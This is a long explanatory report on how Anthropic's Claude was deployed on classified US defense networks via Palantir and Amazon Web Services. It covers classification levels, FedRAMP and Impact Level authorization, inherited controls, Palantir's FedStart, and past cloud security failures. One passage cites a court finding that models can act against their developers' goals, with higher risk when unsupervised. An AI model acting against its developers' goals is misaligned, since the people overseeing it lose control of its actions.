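# How commercial language models reached classified US military networks through Palantir

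## The companies, networks and levels of secrecy involved

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, through Palantir's software on Amazon Web Services' cloud. The models ran in an environment that the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) had accredited for information up to the secret level. The military's secret network has no open connection to the public internet, which most people used to reach Claude at the time.

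### What a language model consists of

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and generates more text, one small piece at a time. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the department, defines it as an algorithmic system that has learned patterns and associations in language from massive datasets and quickly generates output resembling a human response.

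Installing a commercial language model requires its weights and software to run them. The weights are numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how the model responds. The developer sets them through training, a long computation that gradually adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well and follows instructions. They are then fixed and stored as ordinary files. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a portable drive. Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude. Inference software runs a model by loading its weights into the memory of specialized chips and carrying out the arithmetic.

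The text that goes in is the prompt. It is usually longer than what the user typed, because the application around the model adds its own instructions, the conversation so far and often some documents from a database. The inference software cuts all this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the whole calculation starts again with that token added to the text. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

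exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the text describes a building and only two continuations are in play, "warehouse" with a score of 2 and "depot" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the software draws "warehouse" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero "warehouse" wins every time.

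The same prompt can yield different answers mainly because the model draws each token at random. Each draw depends on the text so far, so two outputs that first differ by one word can end up with different conclusions. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but in practice often not all of it. A server processes many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the chips add numbers. This can change the rounding in the last decimal places, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The weights don't change in any of these cases. Two users who type the same question may also have sent different prompts without knowing it, if the application attached different documents.

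When developers connect a language model to tools, it can generate commands that other software executes, such as a database search or a change to a file. A model used this way is called an agent. In this report, a model's behavior means whatever it outputs or does in response to its inputs, including errors, refusals and actions that nobody requested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Claude and similar models can produce responses that diverge from their developers' goals or carry over mistaken judgments from the training data, and that the risk is higher when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

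### Levels of secrecy and separate networks

The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets out three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. A large amount of unclassified material also needs protection, such as medical records and export-controlled technical drawings. The government calls this controlled unclassified information. It often appears in lists alongside the three levels, but it is not a level of classification.

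| Category | Test | Usual defense network |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled unclassified | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires safeguards | NIPRNet |
| Confidential | Disclosure could damage national security | SIPRNet |
| Secret | Disclosure could do serious damage | SIPRNet |
| Top secret | Disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage | JWICS |

The environment in the 2024 announcement was rated Impact Level 6 on the Defense Department's scale for cloud services. It can hold information classified up to secret, which the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* described as "one step below top secret". Much ordinary military planning takes place at the secret level, so this limit is less restrictive than it may sound.

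The networks in the table are separate systems. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries unclassified work and connects to the public internet through gateways that the department monitors. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, uses the same protocols, so its email and web pages look familiar, but it has its own equipment and encryption and no open route to the outside. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, is the equivalent for top secret material. An officer who works at two levels often has two computers. Files can cross between networks only through devices that check them against fixed rules, or on approved storage media that an authorized person carries over.

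A commercial chatbot runs on its developer's servers, and prompts reach it over the internet. SIPRNet has no path to those servers. Even if it had one, sending a prompt that contained secret information to servers and staff not authorized to hold it would be a security breach. The model therefore has to run inside SIPRNet. Its weights are files, so someone can copy them onto servers there, and prompts and outputs then stay within the network.

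Models also run on the department's unclassified networks, and accounts of "the Pentagon's AI" often don't distinguish them from the classified ones. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the classified systems and unclassified tools such as GenAI.mil, the department's general platform for generative AI. The platform a model runs on also limits what it can do. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and that users couldn't build agents or use the model in their email inboxes. The official estimated that four hours of work on government systems took twenty minutes at home with a paid Claude account. This is one person's impression of an unclassified platform, but it suggests that a model on a government network may not do everything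 its commercial version does.

Security clearances are granted to people and companies. A person needs both a clearance and a work-related need to know before seeing classified material. Anthropic obtained a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The clearance allowed the company to support classified projects, but putting software on a network requires a separate authorization, which is an official's written decision to accept the security risk of running a particular system. The 2024 announcement uses the older term, "accreditation".

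### Who does what

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, trains Claude and supplies it to the department or to a contractor, but has no further role in the installation. Since March 2025 it has also supplied Claude Gov, versions of Claude for national security customers. These versions refuse fewer requests involving classified or military material. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses, and described the company as the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks. Anthropic also writes a usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of its models. Two of those terms led to its break with the department in 2026.

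Palantir, a data-analysis company whose customers were mostly in government and defense for much of its history, supplies the software that connects users to the model. Its general product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), assembles prompts from a customer's data, sends them to a language model and feeds the outputs into the customer's procedures. As evidence of AIP's value, Anthropic and Palantir's 2024 announcement cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This example comes from the sellers and involves commercial office work, so it is weak evidence of how well the same software would handle intelligence reports.

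The Maven Smart System is Palantir's military product for intelligence, planning and targeting. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that many of Maven's prompts and workflows depended on Claude. In the military's main intelligence systems, Claude sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped analysts identify possible targets, according to a BBC report relayed by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. "It can't pull a trigger," Scientific American wrote of Claude's role. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also denied on television in October 2026 that AI picks the targets. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the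 Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, that is a thousandfold cut in working hours. The figure comes from the vendor and measures only speed. Such a cut also leaves one person far less time to check each strike, however the work is formally divided between the software and its user.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, provides the computers and SageMaker, the managed service that the partners used to deploy Claude in AIP. Some Claude models had become available earlier in 2024 in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for US government work. Amazon is also a key investor in Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted.

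The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the department's network infrastructure and decides which cloud services meet which Impact Level. Palantir and Amazon Web Services both held its Level 6 accreditation by November 2024 and, according to the announcement, were among a limited number of companies that did. The partners mentioned no accreditation of Claude itself at that level. DISA had approved the environment in which Claude was placed, and much of what follows concerns how far such an approval extends to the model inside it.

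The last party involved is the command, the military organization whose staff use the system. US Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, is one user of Maven. An official there or in a similar body has to grant the system an authority to operate, which is permission to run it on that organization's network. The command's staff write the prompts and decide what to do with the outputs. Maven's users are varied. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, showed a National Guard Bureau captain working in Maven in February 2026. A month later they interviewed a Marine colonel, Arlon Smith, who said that the Marine Corps would use Maven without Claude, in line with new guidance from the department.

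As Smith's answer suggests, the model is a replaceable part of the system. According to Sankar, by October 2026 the department was instead using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (which anyone may download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Stan reported that people who build applications on the system choose among these models. Scientific American explained that replacing a model still takes work, because staff have built their prompts and habits around the old one, and the new one needs its own security approvals before it can be used on a classified system.

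### Chronology

Most of these dates come from the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

- November 7, 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announce that Claude is available in Palantir's secret-level environment.
- March 2025: The Defense Department begins to use Claude Gov.
- June 2025: Claude receives authorization for sensitive unclassified defense work.
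- July 2025: The Defense Department awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- February 27, 2026: President Donald Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the company's designation as a supply chain risk.
- August 27, 2026: The district court in California rules that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful.
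- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the department's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- October 2026: The Defense Department confirms that it has stopped using Anthropic's products, as 吳 relayed from the BBC.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

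## How FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels work

US agencies used to review and authorize cloud services separately, even when many of them bought the same ones. In 2011 the government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), now part of the General Services Administration, so that a cloud provider could go through one standard review and agencies could reuse the results. FedRAMP covers only unclassified data. The Defense Department starts from FedRAMP's reviews, adds its own requirements, and decides separately which services may hold classified data.

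AI companies that want federal customers generally need their own authorization or a partner that has one. FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* quotes Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that represents OpenAI among others, calling authorization "a license to participate".

In May 2026 FedRAMP began calling its authorizations "certifications" and replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D. The Defense Department's cloud requirements use the older names.

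### The steps of an authorization

The steps are much the same for a civilian agency and a military command. FedRAMP (2026) sets the time limits for applications at its highest level. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Department's main rulebook for cloud services, sets the time limits for monitoring.

| Step | Who does it | Resulting document | Timing |
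|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the data | The organization that will use the service | Security categorization | Before it chooses a service |
| Choose the controls | FedRAMP, with additions from DISA for defense use | Control baseline | Set in advance for each level |
| Describe the safeguards | The cloud provider | System security plan | Checked by the provider within 7 days before it applies |
| Test the safeguards | An outside assessor | Assessment plan and assessment report | Finished within 3 months before the application |
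| List unresolved weaknesses | The cloud provider | Plan of action and milestones | Open until the provider fixes them |
| Accept the risk | An authorizing official | Signed letter or memo | Defense memos have an expiry date |
| Monitor the service | The provider and an outside assessor | Scan results and a new assessment report | Monthly scans, yearly assessment |

The organization grades its data by how much harm would result if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. It rates the harm in each case as low, moderate or high. A military base's published bus timetable would rate low for leaks, but altering it could still strand people. Military organizations make these ratings under CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems.

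The ratings determine which safeguards the service needs. Federal agencies draw these from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each entry is a security control, a single safeguard that an assessor can check. Control AC-7, for example, limits failed log-in attempts. NIST leaves the number of attempts and the time window blank for each organization to fill in, and calls these blanks parameters. Many controls have enhancements, which add to the basic requirement. For example, AC-2 covers the management of user accounts, and its third enhancement adds disabling accounts that should no longer be in use.

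The catalogue holds more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families, and a baseline is a selection from them. FedRAMP's current baselines are called Rev5, after the catalogue's fifth revision. When FedRAMP introduced them, they contained 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, including enhancements, according to its *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. The June 2026 list for Class D, the new name for High, has 409.

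| Family | Controls in Class D | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 50 | Limit failed log-in attempts |
| Awareness and training | 6 | Train staff about insider threats |
| Audit and accountability | 27 | Log events and protect the logs |
| Assessment, authorization and monitoring | 15 | Hire testers to attack the system |
| Configuration management | 34 | Keep an inventory of components |
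| Contingency planning | 35 | Back up the system |
| Identification and authentication | 30 | Require a second proof of identity |
| Incident response | 24 | Respond to spills of sensitive data |
| Maintenance | 12 | Inspect maintenance tools |
| Media protection | 10 | Erase storage devices |
| Physical and environmental protection | 26 | Install emergency lighting |
| Planning | 7 | Set rules of behavior for users |
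| Personnel security | 11 | Screen staff |
| Risk assessment | 13 | Scan for known vulnerabilities |
| System and services acquisition | 25 | Analyze the developer's code |
| System and communications protection | 35 | Encrypt data in transit |
| System and information integrity | 35 | Fix software flaws |
| Supply chain risk management | 14 | Check for counterfeit parts |

The 2026 list omits two of NIST's control families, one on an organization's overall security program and the other on personal information. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released* (2023) explained that FedRAMP leaves the first to the agencies. The list also omits CA-5, which requires a plan of action and milestones, and this accounts for the drop from 410 controls to 409. DISA's rulebook still calls for such plans. None of the 409 titles mentions the outputs of an AI model.

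The provider writes a system security plan, which defines the authorization boundary (the equipment and software under review) and describes how the provider meets each control. An outside firm then examines documents, interviews staff and tests the system against the plan. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation accredits these firms and FedRAMP gives final approval, but the provider hires the firm that assesses it. A firm that wants repeat business therefore has some reason to be lenient, and later reviews by government staff are partly a check on this.

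Assessors nearly always find vulnerabilities. DISA sorts them into three categories, from those that would directly and immediately expose, corrupt or disable a system to those that only weaken a protective measure. The provider lists each unresolved vulnerability with a planned fix and a date. An official can approve a service while vulnerabilities remain on this list, so an authorization means that a named person considered the remaining risk acceptable and does not guarantee that the service is secure.

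On the civilian side, the authorizing official usually works at a sponsoring agency and signs a letter that is sent to FedRAMP. The 2026 rules also offer a path without a sponsor. On the defense side, DISA's assessors write a recommendation, a department-wide working group called the DSAWG comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides, according to DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025). DISA has said its own assessment usually takes three months, according to an older report by ExecutiveGov. The FedRAMP review adds to that time, and averaged more than a year before the recent reforms.

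After approval, the provider scans for vulnerabilities every month and pays for a new outside assessment every year. It must give the Defense Department 30 days' notice of any significant change, meaning one likely to affect the system's security. If the provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk, DISA's official can revoke the authorization.

### What each Impact Level requires

FedRAMP's levels describe how much harm a security failure could do. The Defense Department's Impact Levels describe kinds of data, and each also has rules about who may share the hardware, who may maintain it and how users connect. The four Impact Levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA merged Levels 1 and 3 into the others years ago, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

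The definitions below follow DISA's January 2025 rulebook. *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a guide from the vendor Knox Systems, lists a later release from December 2025.

| | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified | Controlled unclassified | Controlled unclassified that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Classified up to secret |
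| Other customers | Anyone may share the hardware | Others may share the hardware behind strong virtual separation | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | Dedicated, closed secret environment for federal customers |
| Provider's staff with access | No citizenship rule | US persons | US persons | US citizens, with at least a secret clearance |
| Usual defense connection | Internet | NIPRNet | NIPRNet | SIPRNet |
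| FedRAMP starting point | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |

"US persons" include permanent residents as well as citizens. A national security system is one the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, even if its data is unclassified. Virtual separation uses software to keep customers apart on the same machine, while physical separation puts them on different machines.

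At Level 2, the department accepts FedRAMP's approval without issuing a written decision of its own. From Level 4 up, it requires its own written decision and extra controls from CNSSI 1253. ExecutiveGov reported that Gordon Bass, then chief of DISA's assessment and certification branch, said Level 4 required about 10 percent more controls than FedRAMP's 325. That count predates the current baselines, but it suggests that most of the checking at Level 4 is FedRAMP's.

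The rule on separation at Level 5 is less settled than the table suggests. One passage of DISA's rulebook permits virtual separation from customers outside the department at Levels 2, 4 and 5. A more specific passage requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government at Level 5, but DISA marked that passage as under review. A provider would need to ask DISA which passage applies before buying hardware.

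Data above Level 2 must stay in places under US jurisdiction, including some bases abroad. At every level, the provider may use the department's data only as the contract specifies, so an AI company could not train a model on military users' prompts unless its contract allowed it.

FedRAMP has no equivalent of Level 6 because its baselines, even the highest, called High, cover only unclassified information. The Defense Department uses the High baseline as a starting list of controls for secret systems, but defense officials decide whether to put secret data on a service. DISA calls it inaccurate to describe an Impact Level as a FedRAMP level, though vendors often advertise the two together. DISA's rulebook does not cover cloud services for top secret data, and the intelligence agencies approve their own.

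### Provisional authorization and authority to operate

When DISA's official approves a cloud service at Level 4, 5 or 6, the official grants it a provisional authorization, confirming to the rest of the department that the service meets the requirements for that level. The authorization covers only that service and does not by itself allow any command to use it.

Each command (a "mission owner" in the department's terms) also needs an authority to operate for its own system. Its authorizing official reads DISA's documents, assesses what the command controls, and accepts the risk for the command's data. The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A command that rents bare computing capacity has to secure the operating systems and applications it installs. One that subscribes to a finished application is responsible for less, mainly its user accounts, its policies and its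 configuration of the product.

Two commands can use the same Level 5 service under the same provisional authorization and run very different risks. One might give 40 trained analysts access to a single database, while the other connects its personnel records and hands out administrator accounts freely. Only each command's own officials can notice the risks its choices create.

An authority to operate from one part of the department normally covers use only within that part. DISA can issue one for the whole department if a service is important enough. Otherwise, each new user must get its own, although it can reuse much of the paperwork.

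The second step depends on officials reading what DISA sends them. In an audit published in February 2023, the Defense Department's inspector general found that authorizing officials in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had approved systems on commercial clouds without reviewing all the required documents.

### From FedRAMP High to Level 5 and Level 6

A company whose document-search service already holds FedRAMP High, for example, can easily reach Level 4, because the Defense Department accepts the High review and checks mainly the service's general readiness and the company's policy on staff clearances. To reach Level 5, the company has to add the following.

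- **A sponsor.** Some part of the Defense Department has to support the application.
- **Controls.** The company implements the CNSSI 1253 controls for data with high confidentiality and integrity needs, and a further set if the service will host national security systems. Its assessor tests them and DISA checks the report.
- **Hardware.** The company moves the service onto machines that it does not share with customers outside the federal government.
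- **Staff.** Only US persons may have access. Those who can reach customer data generally need a Tier 4 background investigation, the government's check for high-risk positions of public trust. Others need the lighter Tier 2.
- **Network.** Defense users connect privately through the department's gateways. The service has to keep working if the department cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict or an attack, so it can't depend on public internet services such as outside address lookup.
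- **Log-in.** Users identify themselves with the department's smart card.

Level 6 requires more than another round of controls.

- **A classified contract.** The government can clear the company's building only if a contract requires it.
- **A second copy of the service.** It runs on dedicated hardware in a facility approved for secret data. The systems that manage it have to be inside the same closed environment.
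- **Cleared staff.** Everyone with access is a US citizen with at least a secret clearance. Staff whose work could affect the whole government need a Tier 5 investigation, the most thorough kind, and the company needs at least five people who have passed one.
- **Controls.** CNSSI 1253 has a separate supplement for classified information.
- **Network and log-in.** Users connect over SIPRNet and identify themselves with its own hardware tokens.
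- **A joint review.** DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency both validate the assessor's report before DISA's official decides.

Almost all the requirements on the Level 6 list concern buildings, people and connections. DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. Moving from unclassified to secret data therefore changes who can reach the software and from where, but may change little about what it does.

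A company can't get a Level 6 authorization without a classified contract, yet defense procurement rules normally require the authorization before the department awards a cloud contract. The rules allow exceptions, such as when the department's chief information officer waives the requirement or the service will run in government buildings. Companies that already do classified work don't have this problem, and companies without that history can also avoid it by running their software in an environment that another company has already had accredited.

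### What changed in 2025 and 2026

FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by mid-2024 the program had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, averaged under 50 authorizations a year and had more than 75 services waiting. In March 2025 it announced FedRAMP 20x, which is meant to replace the existing Rev5 process entirely. Providers using Rev5 describe in prose how they meet each control. Under 20x, providers show that they achieve a shorter set of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and automate as much of the evidence as they can.

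FedRAMP's output rose quickly, to 144 authorizations by its own count in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and it reported that it had cleared the backlog. The average authorization time fell from more than a year to about five weeks, according to GovWhitePapers, while FedRAMP lost 50 employees and about half its budget. But the 20x pilot had produced only 12 authorizations by then, all at the Low level. Most of the early gain came from handling conventional applications faster, so it is weak evidence that the new method works better.

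In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP's published conditions included single sign-on, the ability to meet 20x requirements within two months, and a guarantee that customer data and anything learned from it would stay with the customer unless the customer agreed otherwise. A service also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. ChatGPT joined the priority list on September 2 (FedRAMP, 2026, change log). Services on the list could also enter the next pilot, at the Moderate level, which drew 14 qualifying submissions and granted its first authorizations on March 6, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

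This priority is of limited help with military work. FedRAMP did not announce the first full 20x certification at Class C, formerly Moderate, until November 2026. For Class D, formerly High, it had only published proposed requirements for a pilot. Since Levels 5 and 6 start from FedRAMP High, a company that wants sensitive defense work still has to take the older Rev5 route, which is open to new applications until June 11, 2027.

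Rev5 has also become looser. FedRAMP used to fill in most of the blanks in NIST's controls, for instance by requiring a provider to repeat a check at least every 30 days. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that FedRAMP would remove the vast majority of these values and let providers set and document their own. FedRAMP argued that providers in practice treated the minimum as a maximum, so a company that ran a check daily for its commercial customers would promise the government only one every 30 days. This is plausible for well-run companies, but only the 30-day rule forced careless ones to run the check at all, and now an agency has to notice when a company has chosen a poor value. The Defense Department sets its own values for Levels 4 to 6, so military customers keep more of the old protection, at least under the January 2025 rulebook.

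The same reform replaces most of the system security plan with two shorter, machine-readable documents, one describing the service and the other recording how it meets each requirement. New 20x applicants have had to follow the new rules since July 4, 2026, and the rules apply to Rev5 from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Some requirements have become stricter. Providers must report on their security every quarter and notify the government of some incidents within 15 minutes.

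The Defense Department started its own overhaul in September 2025, when it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase process that covers a system from design to daily operation. The department said that the previous framework had relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes". Under the new process, software monitors a system continuously, and officials concentrate on the controls that matter most and reuse one another's assessments. The aim is to keep a system's authority to operate current as evidence comes in, instead of having officials rebuild it periodically.

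The announcement did not list which controls would become optional or set target times, so there is no benchmark yet for the promised speed. The change was also incomplete well into 2026. In July, the old framework's governing instruction was still in the online library of the DoD's chief information officer (CIO). GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reported that Kirsten Davies, who holds that post, described the overhaul of both the framework and the authority to operate as work in progress.

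### Authorized services that failed

In May and June 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online, which had FedRAMP authorization. The victims were 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The hackers had obtained a digital signing key for consumer accounts that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let the key open government accounts too. FedRAMP's baseline includes controls for managing such keys. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft or any assessor did. It was able to because it paid extra for detailed logs.

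The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of government and industry experts, concluded in its 2024 review that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that FedRAMP be able to order special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents. By then, Microsoft had agreed with the government's cybersecurity agency to provide more of the logs for free.

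In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive unclassified data. DISA's rulebook bars foreign persons from access to such systems, so Microsoft had the engineers pass instructions to "digital escorts", cleared workers in the United States who entered the commands. Many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department in early 2025 mentioned escorted access but not that the engineers were in China.

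Microsoft said it had followed government requirements, and then stopped using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, sent the company a formal letter of concern and required an outside audit. The controls on staff access had been in place throughout, but the department had approved a description that left out the fact it would have cared about most, the use of engineers in China. Assessors who test a system against the provider's own plan may not discover such an omission.

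Customers can also cause security failures. In February 2023 a security researcher, Anurag Sen, found a server that exposed internal US military emails to anyone online who knew its address. The server was in Microsoft's cloud for government customers and held about three terabytes of data, much of it from US Special Operations Command. Someone had apparently configured it without a password. After TechCrunch alerted the government, the command secured the server, opened an investigation and said that nobody had hacked its systems. Nothing suggested a fault in the cloud service. The command was responsible for password-protecting the server, and DISA's approval of a cloud provider does not protect against such mistakes by customers.

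## How software runs under Palantir's existing accreditation

A software company that runs its product inside an accredited environment can count many of that environment's safeguards, called inherited controls, as its own. Suppose Amazon guards a data center, and an assessor has already checked the guards, locks and visitor records. A company that rents computers there doesn't need its own guards, and its assessor doesn't have to visit the building. The company's security plan cites Amazon's authorization instead.

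FedRAMP's template for these plans, copied in a Hugging Face dataset, has tick-boxes for each control. The provider marks whether it supplies the safeguard itself, leaves it to the customer, shares responsibility for it with the customer or inherits it from an existing authorization.

### Who covers which control

Up to four parties share responsibility for security in Palantir's environment. The cloud provider, such as Amazon, covers the buildings, power and hardware. Palantir covers the platform, which includes the operating systems, network rules, monitoring and Kubernetes, an open-source program that runs applications across many machines and restarts them when they fail. The guest company covers its own application. The agency covers its users, including who gets an account and what data they may load. Each party inherits the safeguards of those before it but must still do its own share.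 For example, the agency must close former employees' accounts even if the data center is physically secure.

Companies record the division in a customer responsibility matrix, which many share only on request. GitLab includes its matrix in the package that agencies request from FedRAMP, and Google provides one under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP implementation guide*. The table below is therefore a reconstruction, and Palantir's actual division may differ in places. It draws on Palantir's guides, mainly its *Shared security responsibility model*, and on documents from three comparable services: *Shared responsibilities* from cloud.gov (the government's own hosting platform), NASA's *AppDat Customer Responsibilities*, and a guide from the software company Atlassian.

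| Control | Cloud provider | Palantir | Guest company | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3, physical access | Guards the data center | Inherits | Inherits | Guards its own offices |
| MP-6, erasing storage | Wipes retired disks | Inherits | Inherits | Wipes its own laptops |
| SC-7, network boundary | Protects the outer network | Filters traffic to the platform | Marks which parts accept outside traffic | Controls traffic from its devices |
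| SC-8, data in transit | Secures its own links | Supplies encryption certificates | Encrypts the application's connections | Connects from approved devices |
| CM-2, standard configuration | Hardware | Platform | Application | Its own settings |
| RA-5, vulnerability scans | Scans its own systems | Scans the platform and guests' packages | Acts on the results | Scans its own devices |
| SI-2, fixing flaws | Repairs its own systems | Patches the platform and delivers guests' updates | Writes fixes for the application | Updates its own devices |
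| AU-2, event logging | Logs access to hardware | Logs platform events | Logs actions in the application | Decides which records it needs |
| AC-6, least privilege | Limits its own staff | Limits its own staff | Defines user roles | Assigns the roles |
| AC-7, failed log-ins | Limits attempts by its staff | Limits attempts by its staff | Connects to the agency's log-in system | Sets the limit for its users |

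A team whose software runs under another organization's accreditation still has paperwork to do. Under NASA's *Tenant Shared Service Agreement*, a team that puts an application on the shared AppDat platform at Johnson Space Center gets a list of the controls it has to handle, posted as tasks in its code repository. NASA supplies default descriptions of how an application meets them, and the team either confirms these or writes its own. The defaults save work, though a hurried team could confirm one without checking it.

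If the guest's application contains a language model, the guest is responsible for the model as it is for the application's other components. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, and a model is a software component that runs inside one. An agency that inherits the whole package gets evidence about who can reach the model and how the connection is encrypted, but not about how often the model's answers are wrong.

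### Which authorizations Palantir holds

Palantir calls its accredited environment Palantir Federal Cloud Service. When the service reached Level 6 in October 2022, only Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also had cloud services at that level, according to Palantir (2022). Palantir's announcements don't always name the cloud that the service runs on.

| Date | Authorization | Underlying cloud or hardware |
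|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FedRAMP and Level 5 | Unspecified |
| October 2022 | Level 6 | Amazon's, at least for Claude in 2024 |
| April 2023 | FedRAMP and Levels 4 and 5 | Microsoft Azure |
| November 2024 | FedRAMP High | Unspecified |
| February 2026 | Levels 5 and 6, extended beyond the cloud | Hardware that the customer chooses |

The Azure entry comes from Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Federal Cloud Services Reaches FedRamp Authorization* (2023), which relayed a company press release. FedRAMP's marketplace confirms the High authorization and lists two environments. One runs Palantir's products, including AIP, and has 18 authorizations, according to FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*. The other, Supporting Services, runs other companies' software, and FedRAMP lists 6 authorizations for it.

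Guests don't automatically get every accreditation level that Palantir holds. The standard environments for guests are accredited for FedRAMP and Level 5, so they hold unclassified data. In February 2026 Palantir announced that guests could also use its authorization on customers' own hardware, but did not specify at which level.

### How FedStart works

Other companies pay to run their software under Palantir's accreditation through a service called FedStart. Each company provides a container image, which packages the application with the software libraries it needs, and a Helm chart, which contains the instructions for running the application on Kubernetes.

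Palantir's *Getting started* lists the technical conditions. The application must run without administrator rights, which limits what an intruder could do after taking it over. It must encrypt its connections with a recent protocol and with ciphers compatible with a federal standard. The only managed cloud services it may depend on are a few of Amazon's, for databases and storage. The vendor has to package its own replacement for any others, which could mean substantial rewriting if it built its product around another cloud.

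The guest then adds a few lines to the chart so that the application uses Palantir's encryption certificates, and publishes it as a release in Apollo, Palantir's deployment software. Through Apollo, the guest installs the release in a part of the environment that Palantir has set aside for it. To update the application, the guest publishes a new release, and Apollo generates an upgrade plan.

Apollo can also scan each release for known vulnerabilities, rescan it daily and recall it if it has any. Palantir's *Managing vulnerabilities* describes this as an advanced feature that is off by default for Apollo customers, but Palantir advertises scanning as part of FedStart. The scans compare the guest's components with public lists of reported flaws, so they are good at catching an outdated library but would probably miss a new mistake in the guest's own code.

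Updates take an extra step on networks with no internet connection. For Palantir's own products at Level 6, Apollo prepares an export file, Palantir's operations staff transfer it under the security rules for that level, and Apollo installs it on the disconnected network. Palantir reported in 2023 that it could patch or change a service in 3.5 minutes on average, but did not say whether this included the transfer.

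Software still undergoes some review after it joins FedStart. In July 2026 Anthropic added tools for programming and for working with desktop files to its product there. FedRAMP required formal notification of the change, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), and Anthropic offered agencies a summary of a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the software. Each agency must also grant its own authority to operate.

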